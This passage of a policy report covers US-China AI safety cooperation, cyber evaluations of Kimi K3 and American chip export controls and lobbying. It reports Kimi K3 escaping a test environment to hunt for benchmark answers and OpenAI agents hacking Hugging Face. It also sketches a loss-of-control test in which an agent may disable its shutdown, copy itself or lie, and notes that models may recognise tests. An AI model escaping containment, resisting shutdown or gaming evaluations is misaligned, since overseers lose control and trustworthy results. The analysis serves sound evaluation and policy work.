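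In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI evaluated the hacking abilities of Kimi K3. Moonshot had offered the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the institutes found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations.

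K3 was also weaker than the best models in the comparison. The agencies gave it 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser, and it never succeeded in running code of its own choosing. The most capable comparison models succeeded on an average of 20. To measure the American models' full capabilities, the testers had switched off safeguards that are on in the public versions.

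An ordinary criminal therefore had a choice between a stronger American model that would often refuse and a weaker Chinese one that would try to help. The agencies could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, so their estimate of its overall ability is less certain. They also tested it before K3.1 Pro's large improvement in hacking. Their assessment covers only cyber risks, so it cannot show which country's companies are more careful about biological weapons or loss of control.

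Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, staff at Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to defend the platform, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council. Moonshot likewise argues that open weights help organisations inspect and protect their own software. If so, removing material about attacks probably makes a model somewhat less useful to defenders as well.

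Neither country's companies have a good record of containing models during tests. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. American companies have, on the available evidence, stronger written rules and better safeguards on their public products, but their most capable agents caused the more serious known accident.

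### What rivals can share

Critics of the Geneva talks feared that safety meetings would give away secrets. Bucknall and colleagues divide this concern into four risks. Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help a rival catch up. It could reveal other sensitive information, such as weak points in a power grid that researchers study to estimate the damage an AI attack could do. And it could give a hostile partner a chance to commit sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

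They then judge how far each risk applies to four kinds of technical work:

| Area of work | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Other secrets revealed | Opportunity for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
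| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights from theft. They are the safest to exchange because their drafters mostly write down what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies can push for standards that suit their own products.

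Verification methods check a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The partners can agree in advance what an inspector will learn. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector inside a data centre might still notice its security systems, and a partner could design a method that it secretly knew how to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people to find faults in them.

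Sharing infrastructure, such as computers and software for safety experiments, is riskier because a partner can use the same computers to build a stronger model. Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do. Testers often need clever techniques to bring out a model's full ability, and those techniques can also improve a product. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" raised its scores in tests, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems.

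These ratings are judgements, and the four areas overlap in practice. The researchers all work at Western institutions, and several belong to the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS and has a stake in cooperation. A Chinese team might rate the areas differently. For example, it might consider an inspection of Chinese data centres far more sensitive than an exchange of tests, because an inspector could see which chips they use.

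The analysis is still useful for the official talks. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods falls mostly under evaluations, one of the riskier areas. Officials could reduce the risk by starting with testing protocols, such as how long to test a model and who should see the results. James Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, reaches a similar position for different reasons. At Brookings in October, he rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data, and suggested standards and guidelines instead.

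### Two shared tests compared

Types of evaluation differ from one another as much as the four areas do. Suppose the two countries want a common test for loss of control. Engineers build an imitation company network, cut off from the internet, and give an AI agent an ordinary job such as tidying old files. Partway through, the agent finds a message that a supervisor will shut it down in ten minutes. It also finds a password that would let it disable the shutdown. The testers record whether it uses the password, copies itself to another machine or lies about what it did.

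The two countries could share the simulated network, the instructions and the scoring rules. Each would run the test on its own models, so neither would have to hand over a model. They would need to agree on the number of runs, because rare behaviour is easy to miss. If an agent never misbehaves in 100 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%, compared with about 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs.

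This test contains little that would help a rival build a better product or weapon. The password is fake and the network contains no real secrets. The test measures what an agent chooses to do when the means are readily available, so the testers do not have to reveal their best methods for breaking into computers. A test of whether an agent could escape from a well-defended network would be more sensitive to share, because it would measure hacking skill.

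Making the result meaningful is harder. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, or a developer may train it on the published scenario. The partners could publish a few examples and let each country write private variants to the same specification. At the same Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named loss-of-control tests and models that notice testing as subjects for technical exchange. He also asked how to build sandboxes, or sealed test environments, that can contain these models.

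If the two countries wanted a common test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, specialists would write questions about the steps where an untrained person is most likely to fail, along with correct answers. The answers could help a weapon maker. Even without the answers, the questions would show which steps a government's scientists consider hardest, and perhaps what its intelligence agencies know about foreign programmes.

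The scores would be sensitive too. A group that wanted a dangerous model could use the test to measure its progress, and a government might learn which of its rival's models was most useful for weapons research. To get a reliable score, testers would have to try to defeat the model's refusals, and the prompts that worked could be used against the public version. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that even unofficial talks can accidentally reveal a country's level of offensive ability.

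The US and China could share the outline of a test for biological risks and keep its contents secret. They might agree that testers should compare people using the model with people using only the internet, and that a developer should withhold a model that gives novices substantial help. Each government would write its own questions. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, expects the same division, in which some evaluations are classified and scientists standardise others for open use.

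This would leave each country relying on the other's word that a model had passed. Secure computing might eventually help by running one side's secret questions on the other's model without either side seeing what the other had supplied. Bucknall and colleagues say early demonstrations suggest this is possible. However, two governments that distrust each other would also have to trust the computing system. Loss-of-control tests are a much better place to start, even though an American official may find tests for biological weapons risks easier to explain to Congress.

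### Safety research that improves products

The most serious technical objection to these exchanges is that making AI safer often makes it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn awkward text generators into popular chatbots. A rival that learned a better version of the method would gain a model that was both safer and more competitive.

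The objection is especially strong for AI agents. Customers, including armies, will pay more for an agent that can follow instructions reliably for a whole day. If American researchers taught a Chinese company how to make agents this reliable, they might reduce the risk of an accident but also help the company win business.

Bucknall and colleagues accept that this happens but say it depends on the kind of work. Proving how much computing power a developer used does not make its model more capable, and neither does agreeing on when to report an accident. They add that if a project would advance dangerous capabilities too much, that may be a reason not to pursue it at all, even without a foreign partner.

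The reply is convincing for protocols and most verification. However, protocols are safe to share largely because both sides already know what goes into them, so neither learns much. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later research, so their ratings cannot show whether cooperation on the safest topics would prevent many accidents.

Containment may offer a better balance. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made an accidental war less likely without making Soviet weapons more powerful, and American officials could explain them without revealing how their own weapons worked. Similarly, a sandbox that an agent cannot escape would protect American networks from a Chinese model's mistakes without making the model more capable.

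The comparison is imperfect, because a reliable sandbox also lets a company train risky agents more confidently, and a description of its defences could help an attacker. Engineers could avoid some of these risks by sharing general designs and accounts of past failures while keeping the details of working systems private. Moonshot and OpenAI each had an escape to explain in the summer of 2026, so both could have contributed.

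## Export controls on AI chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and serving it to customers takes many more. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the best ones, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The Chinese government wants to change these restrictions more than any other part of American AI policy, but the US government has refused to negotiate over relaxing them in return for safety commitments.

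### How the controls work

A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to ship a controlled chip to China. The bureau refuses almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" it can approve a sale that meets its conditions.

The bureau's main measure of a chip is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold for needing a licence is 4,800. A weaker chip can also need a licence if it has high performance for its size, because a buyer could otherwise link many small chips to do the work of a large one.

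These are approximate figures for three Nvidia chips, with the policy in early December 2026 on direct sales from the United States to China:

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case-by-case review |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, where US export law would not normally apply. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or design software, so the US government can also stop a Taiwanese factory from making advanced chips for Huawei.

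The Entity List restricts particular buyers, who may need a licence even for goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely. A listed company could get around this by ordering through a subsidiary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) explains that in September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to any firm at least 50% owned by listed parties. The bureau suspended the Affiliates Rule within weeks, as part of a trade deal with Beijing.

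### Four years of moving limits

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that combined high performance with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which calculated as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, it also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below a limit of 2,400 in the new rules. The H20 was poor for training, but it moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which made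 it good for running trained models.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security targeted the supplies China needs to make its own chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened the rules on foreign-made goods. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List.

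A month later, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

Policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed twice in 2025. In April the administration imposed a licence requirement that stopped sales to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration agreed to grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

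In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review on several conditions:

- the chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second
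- shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers
- exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them
- an independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips before export
- the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely

The bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

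### Rented chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting advanced chips in other countries and using them over the internet. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes how they used this loophole.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department was also investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China itself. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed.

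The bureau released a rule on remote access on 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP in total, and counts data centres that share work over a network as one.

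The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The cluster DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024 had about 2.7 times as much computing power. Small Chinese customers can therefore keep renting chips, but a company that wants to train a leading model will probably need more than the threshold allows. It could perhaps rent from several unconnected operators, though splitting one training run between them would be slow.

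Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

### What Congress may add

The administration could extend the January rule to Blackwell chips without asking Congress, because the rule is a regulation. Many lawmakers want to prevent that. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July they moved to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Tang describes Senate proposals to let Congress review chip licences for China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and make allies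 such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet voted on the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

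Writing a ban into law would also reduce what Trump could offer Beijing. A president can relax a regulation during a negotiation, as Trump did with the H20, but would need Congress to lift a statutory ban before it expired, unless the law allowed exceptions.

### What Chinese developers could still get

Chinese companies had several sources of computing power after 2022. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell them more than a million H20s in 2024 alone. Smugglers supplied better chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. In December 2025, US prosecutors said one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

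Chinese factories supply a growing share of the country's AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei planned for its 2026 generation, the Ascend 950, to have about half the speed of Nvidia's H200 on 8-bit numbers. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, which uses much more electricity. Software is another obstacle. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

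After Washington relaxed its rules, Chinese companies bought few of the newly permitted chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20 and then discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million. Chinese companies also ordered few H200s after the January rule. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

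Part of the shortage is therefore Beijing's choice, but Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access to Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies that want Washington to relax the controls have a motive to exaggerate the damage, although reporting it could also worry their investors.

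Release dates do not show that the controls are widening the gap between Chinese models and the best closed ones. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about half as far behind the best closed models at its release as DeepSeek-R1 had been. The controls may still have kept the gap from closing. This is hard to rule out because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips. Release dates also miss some of the controls' effect, because a company short of chips may match a rival's best model and still be unable to serve as many customers or run as many experiments.

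### Rare earths and other countermeasures

China has responded to the chip rules by restricting materials that American manufacturers need. In August 2023, it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington announced new chip rules.

China's strongest countermeasure is restricting exports of rare earths, whose processing it dominates. It imposed controls on some rare earths in April 2025, during the tariff war, and greatly expanded the controls that October, shortly after the US issued its Affiliates Rule. The October rules copied the American approach of controlling foreign-made goods. A factory outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value.

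The US then suspended the Affiliates Rule after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, while China suspended its October restrictions, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. The US has since extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). China announced a matching two-month extension on 9 November, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported.

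This exchange weakens the American position that export controls are purely a matter of national security and should not be traded for money or concessions. Washington has twice used the controls in bargaining to obtain minerals and magnets, and it has charged Nvidia for permission to sell. So far, it has not offered to relax the controls in return for a Chinese commitment on AI safety.

### Chips at the safety talks

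Beijing has tied export controls to AI safety since the Geneva talks, but Washington kept them out of the September agreement. This separation was harder to maintain in practice than on paper because the same officials handle both subjects. In its press release on the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) unusually attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

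Treasury Secretary Bessent's department wrote the newest chip rule while leading the safety talks, so Chinese negotiators cannot treat the rule as the work of a rival department that he might restrain. However, he has the authority to discuss both the rule and AI safety with them.

The rule came out three days before the Shenzhen summit and tested whether the talks could survive a new dispute. On 17 November, China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue in its statement as reported.

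China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end on 27 November. Beijing could have let the ban return as a countermeasure, but it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination on AI risks.

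Beijing may have held back for reasons unrelated to AI. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Chinese officials blame the new curbs on divisions inside the administration and see Trump as their best chance of stopping more. Retaliating during the visit would have embarrassed him. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes the retaliation as on hold, so Beijing could still act once it sees how Washington enforces the rule.

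The diplomatic relationship may also have slowed the controls. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of restricting chip exports to Megaspeed too late. Tang reported that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. This gives some support to American critics who fear that Washington will hold back on security to protect its talks with Beijing. However, Trump was speaking about the relationship as a whole and did not mention AI safety.

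### The argument that controls destroy trust

In its January 2026 rule, the bureau cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" to explain its licensing policy. Chinese officials read such statements as an admission that Washington wants to keep their country behind. If they are right, an American proposal to limit dangerous training runs could have the same aim. They would have reason to suspect even a sincere proposal, because it would take away the trailing country's chance to catch up.

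Frequent changes to the controls add to the distrust. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US rules, but the US government stopped its sale to China, then allowed it again three months later, partly because of a trade deal involving rare-earth magnets. A Chinese official offered chips in return for a safety commitment couldn't be sure how long the supply would last, and the commitment might be harder to reverse than the chip sales.

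Controls also encourage China to build a supply chain that the United States cannot see or influence. Orders that move from Nvidia to Huawei fund improvements to Huawei's chips. If China eventually makes all the chips it needs, the United States will lose the leverage it gets from withholding them. It will also know less about China's computing power, which matters for safety because many verification proposals depend on counting chips. Smuggling causes a similar problem, since a company with illegal chips has a strong reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres.

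A shortage of chips might make Chinese models less safe. Testing a model thoroughly takes computing power that could otherwise train its successor or serve customers, and a company short of computing power may cut testing first. This is plausible, but I know of no study that measures it. At least one company, Moonshot, still did a safety experiment while chips were scarce, in which it ran a second version of Kimi K3.1 Pro for comparison.

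China began pursuing self-sufficiency in chips years before the AI chip controls, which weakens the supply-chain part of the argument. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015. Its regulators also discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had agreed to allow its sale. Beijing evidently wants independence whether or not American chips are available. The controls have probably made that policy more urgent and more acceptable to Chinese companies, which preferred Nvidia's products when they had a choice.

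Beijing kept meeting with Washington while the export controls were in force, so distrust has not prevented talks. It could still prevent the agreements that would matter most, such as inspections or limits on training AI models, which the two governments have not tried to negotiate.

### The argument for leverage and a lead

Supporters of export controls argue that chips are the most practical way for the United States to influence how fast China's AI develops. Ideas and model weights cross borders in seconds, but chips are physical goods. Only a few companies can make advanced ones, and a data centre full of them is hard to hide.

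A lead would then give American developers time to be careful. Suppose a company discovers that its new model tries to escape from test environments, and needs four months to fix the problem. If the company were three months ahead of China, a Chinese competitor would release an equally capable model before the fix was finished. With the lead of eighteen to twenty-four months that McGuire wants, the company could finish the fix and still be more than a year ahead.

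The American lead might also persuade China to negotiate, as Bessent and McGuire both argue. Washington could then offer to relax some controls in return for commitments it could verify. Chinese dependence on American chips would make those commitments easier to verify if the chips could report their location.

American companies also race one another, which weakens the argument about time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are often only weeks apart, so the company in the example would lose customers to an American rival long before a Chinese one. A lead over China gives American developers time for caution only if the government makes them all wait or they all agree to. No American law requires them to wait, and Trump has said he does not want more guardrails.

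Using the controls as leverage also conflicts with using them to preserve the US lead over China, because Washington has to be willing to relax them, and selling China more chips would shrink the lead. A small concession might serve both aims, such as allowing the sale of a fixed number of H200s in return for a specific commitment. But a Blackwell ban in the defence bill would put the lead first, and Washington has used its leverage in the trade talks to bargain over minerals.

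China still attends safety talks after four years of export controls, so the argument that the controls erode the trust needed for talks currently looks overstated. The argument that they give the United States leverage over safety agreements also looks overstated, because China has not made a binding safety commitment to get the controls lifted.

### Evidence that would separate the two arguments

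Comparing China's reactions to chip controls and other disputes would help show whether the controls do particular damage to safety cooperation. If Beijing cancelled AI meetings after new chip rules but kept them after disputes over tariffs or Taiwan, that would suggest they do. If it cancelled meetings after all of these disputes, the controls would seem to be just one of many sources of friction. One summit that went ahead despite a new rule is weak evidence, because Xi had other reasons to receive Trump.

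If export controls are what prevents trust, relaxing them should lead to more cooperation. Washington made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026, and the two presidents agreed to AI talks in May. This sequence is consistent with the trust argument, but China had bought few of the chips, and its alarm over Anthropic's Mythos in the intervening months may also explain the talks. Stronger evidence would be Chinese officials sharing test results or accepting inspections that they had refused before, after a relaxation that Chinese companies had used.

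Washington could test its leverage by offering to license a set number of H200s if Beijing required its developers to report serious AI incidents within a day. Acceptance would show that easing the controls can secure safety measures. A refusal would suggest that China values independence more than chips, and that American leverage is smaller than supporters believe.

The claim that export controls give American companies time to be cautious depends on how those companies behave. Researchers could compare how long developers test before each major release with the size of the American lead over China at the time. The lead is making developers more cautious if they test for longer when China is further behind, but not if the length of testing depends on when their American rivals release models.

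The next few months will provide some of this evidence. Overseas data centres need licences by 17 February, and the number the bureau grants will show how much computing power Chinese companies lose. If Congress passes the Blackwell ban and Beijing still sends technical experts to the next AI session, the controls will look less damaging to cooperation than their critics expect.

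## American companies for and against chip sales to China

American chipmakers lose customers when the US government restricts chip exports to China, while American AI developers would face stronger Chinese competitors if it lifted the restrictions. Companies on both sides lobby the government, and each argues that the policy that helps its business is also good for the country.

Nvidia has the most at stake. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives an estimate of $50 billion for the sales Nvidia lost to export controls, about 10,000 times what Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The article puts that spending at $4.9 million, up from $640,000 in 2024. Nvidia also employs Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, a leading Washington lobbying firm, on international trade in semiconductors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*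 (2025).

These figures do not include Nvidia's most valuable asset in Washington, which is that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, can talk to Trump directly. Huang met the president several times in 2025, and Trump invited him aboard Air Force One for the trip to Beijing in May 2026. *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that The New York Times counted a dozen ties between the Trump family and Nvidia. These ties help explain why critics suspect that Trump changed a policy as a favour, though they do not prove it.

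### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia mainly argues that chip sales keep China dependent on American technology. AI developers usually write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own software. Those programs do not run directly on Huawei's chips, and rewriting them takes time, so Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips have little reason to switch. Cutting them off would send their orders to Huawei, which might later sell better chips to the rest of the world.

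Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Some administration officials supported his argument. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, then returned to Nvidia's, which suggests that Chinese dependence on American chips is real. But Washington can't preserve that dependence just by allowing sales, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying both the H20 and the H200. The dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply, and Nvidia lobbies against doing so.

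Chinese officials also say the controls disrupt global supply chains and hurt both American and Chinese companies. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, has argued that new chip bills could undermine US competitiveness, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

The interests of Nvidia and its Chinese customers overlap most clearly in the dispute over tracking chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips to prevent smuggling. When Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about alleged backdoors in the H20, they pointed to American proposals of this kind. Nvidia replied within days that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches" and should never have them. Nvidia and Chinese buyers both had reason to oppose the proposals,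 since customers may avoid a chip that reports to a foreign government.

This dispute matters for AI safety because location checks could also help verify compliance with a US-China agreement. Tracking does not require a kill switch, and Nvidia has developed optional software that lets data centres check where their chips are. Beijing would be more likely to accept a system that both governments had designed than one that Congress imposed, but Nvidia's opposition makes either system harder to build.

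Nvidia's sales give it enough reason to make these arguments without instructions from Beijing. It also wants Chinese companies to buy American chips instead of Huawei's, and the Chinese government has resisted this. On that point, its interests are closer to those of Chinese AI developers than to those of the Chinese state.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, has a similar interest because it also designed a chip for the Chinese market. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip limits in the defence bill. A former congressional staff member told Reuters that Nvidia was the biggest opponent of both the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Nvidia declined to comment.

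### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Anthropic is the most outspoken opponent of chip sales to China among AI developers. It spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It spent nearly $2 million of that in the second quarter, when its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

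Anthropic's lobbying disclosures list export controls as a main subject, along with cybersecurity and AI safety standards, but do not show how much it spent on each. The entry for export controls may cover a second dispute besides chip sales, because in June the Commerce Department used such controls against Anthropic itself and the company had to take models offline. Some of its lobbying that quarter was probably an effort to get them back online.

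Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for chip controls in a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek. He wrote that building the strongest models would soon take millions of chips, which China could not obtain if Washington enforced its controls well. The United States and its allies might then be the only countries with such models, and because AI can speed up AI research, a temporary lead could become a lasting one. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

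The comparison is strained because the same chips also run shopping sites and medical software. The essay's argument about computing power is stronger, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only slightly behind the frontier when it was released, which suggests that Chinese developers can come close with far fewer chips than Amodei expected them to need.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting chip sales, because a shortage of chips holds back Moonshot and other cheaper Chinese competitors. It has little Chinese business to lose, because it does not offer its models in China and stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. American developers might also buy the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. But Anthropic takes some risk by campaigning against Nvidia, an important supplier that agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it.

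Anthropic and Nvidia have clashed in public over chip smuggling. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and shipped them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has since acknowledged that smugglers are taking the company's chips to China, so Anthropic was right that smuggling occurs, though the methods it described may not be typical.

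Other AI companies are less committed to export controls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that he doubted the controls alone would work. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and Axios lists copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy among the subjects it lobbied on, but not chip exports. OpenAI would also benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but it has not made the controls a central cause.

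In 2025, Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Both companies buy large numbers of chips for their cloud services and would have had priority over Chinese buyers.

Some supporters of the controls sell neither chips nor models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit, backs the bills in the defence package. It has a tie to the industry through its president, Brad Carson, who also helps lead Public First Action, a political group to which Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have campaigned together for tighter limits, and in March they urged the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences for China.

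### Whether lobbying changed the rules

Nvidia increased its lobbying more than sevenfold in the year that Trump restored H20 sales to China and then allowed H200 sales. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents these decisions as a reward for the companies that spent heavily. The timing is consistent with this, but several decisions also went against Nvidia while Huang had easy access to the president.

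| Decision | Outcome for Nvidia | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: licence requirement for the H20 | Lost sales | The tariff war with China |
| July 2025: H20 licences promised | Regained permission | A deal on rare-earth magnets |
| October 2025: Blackwell chips left out of the Trump-Xi talks | No new market | Opposition from Trump's advisers |
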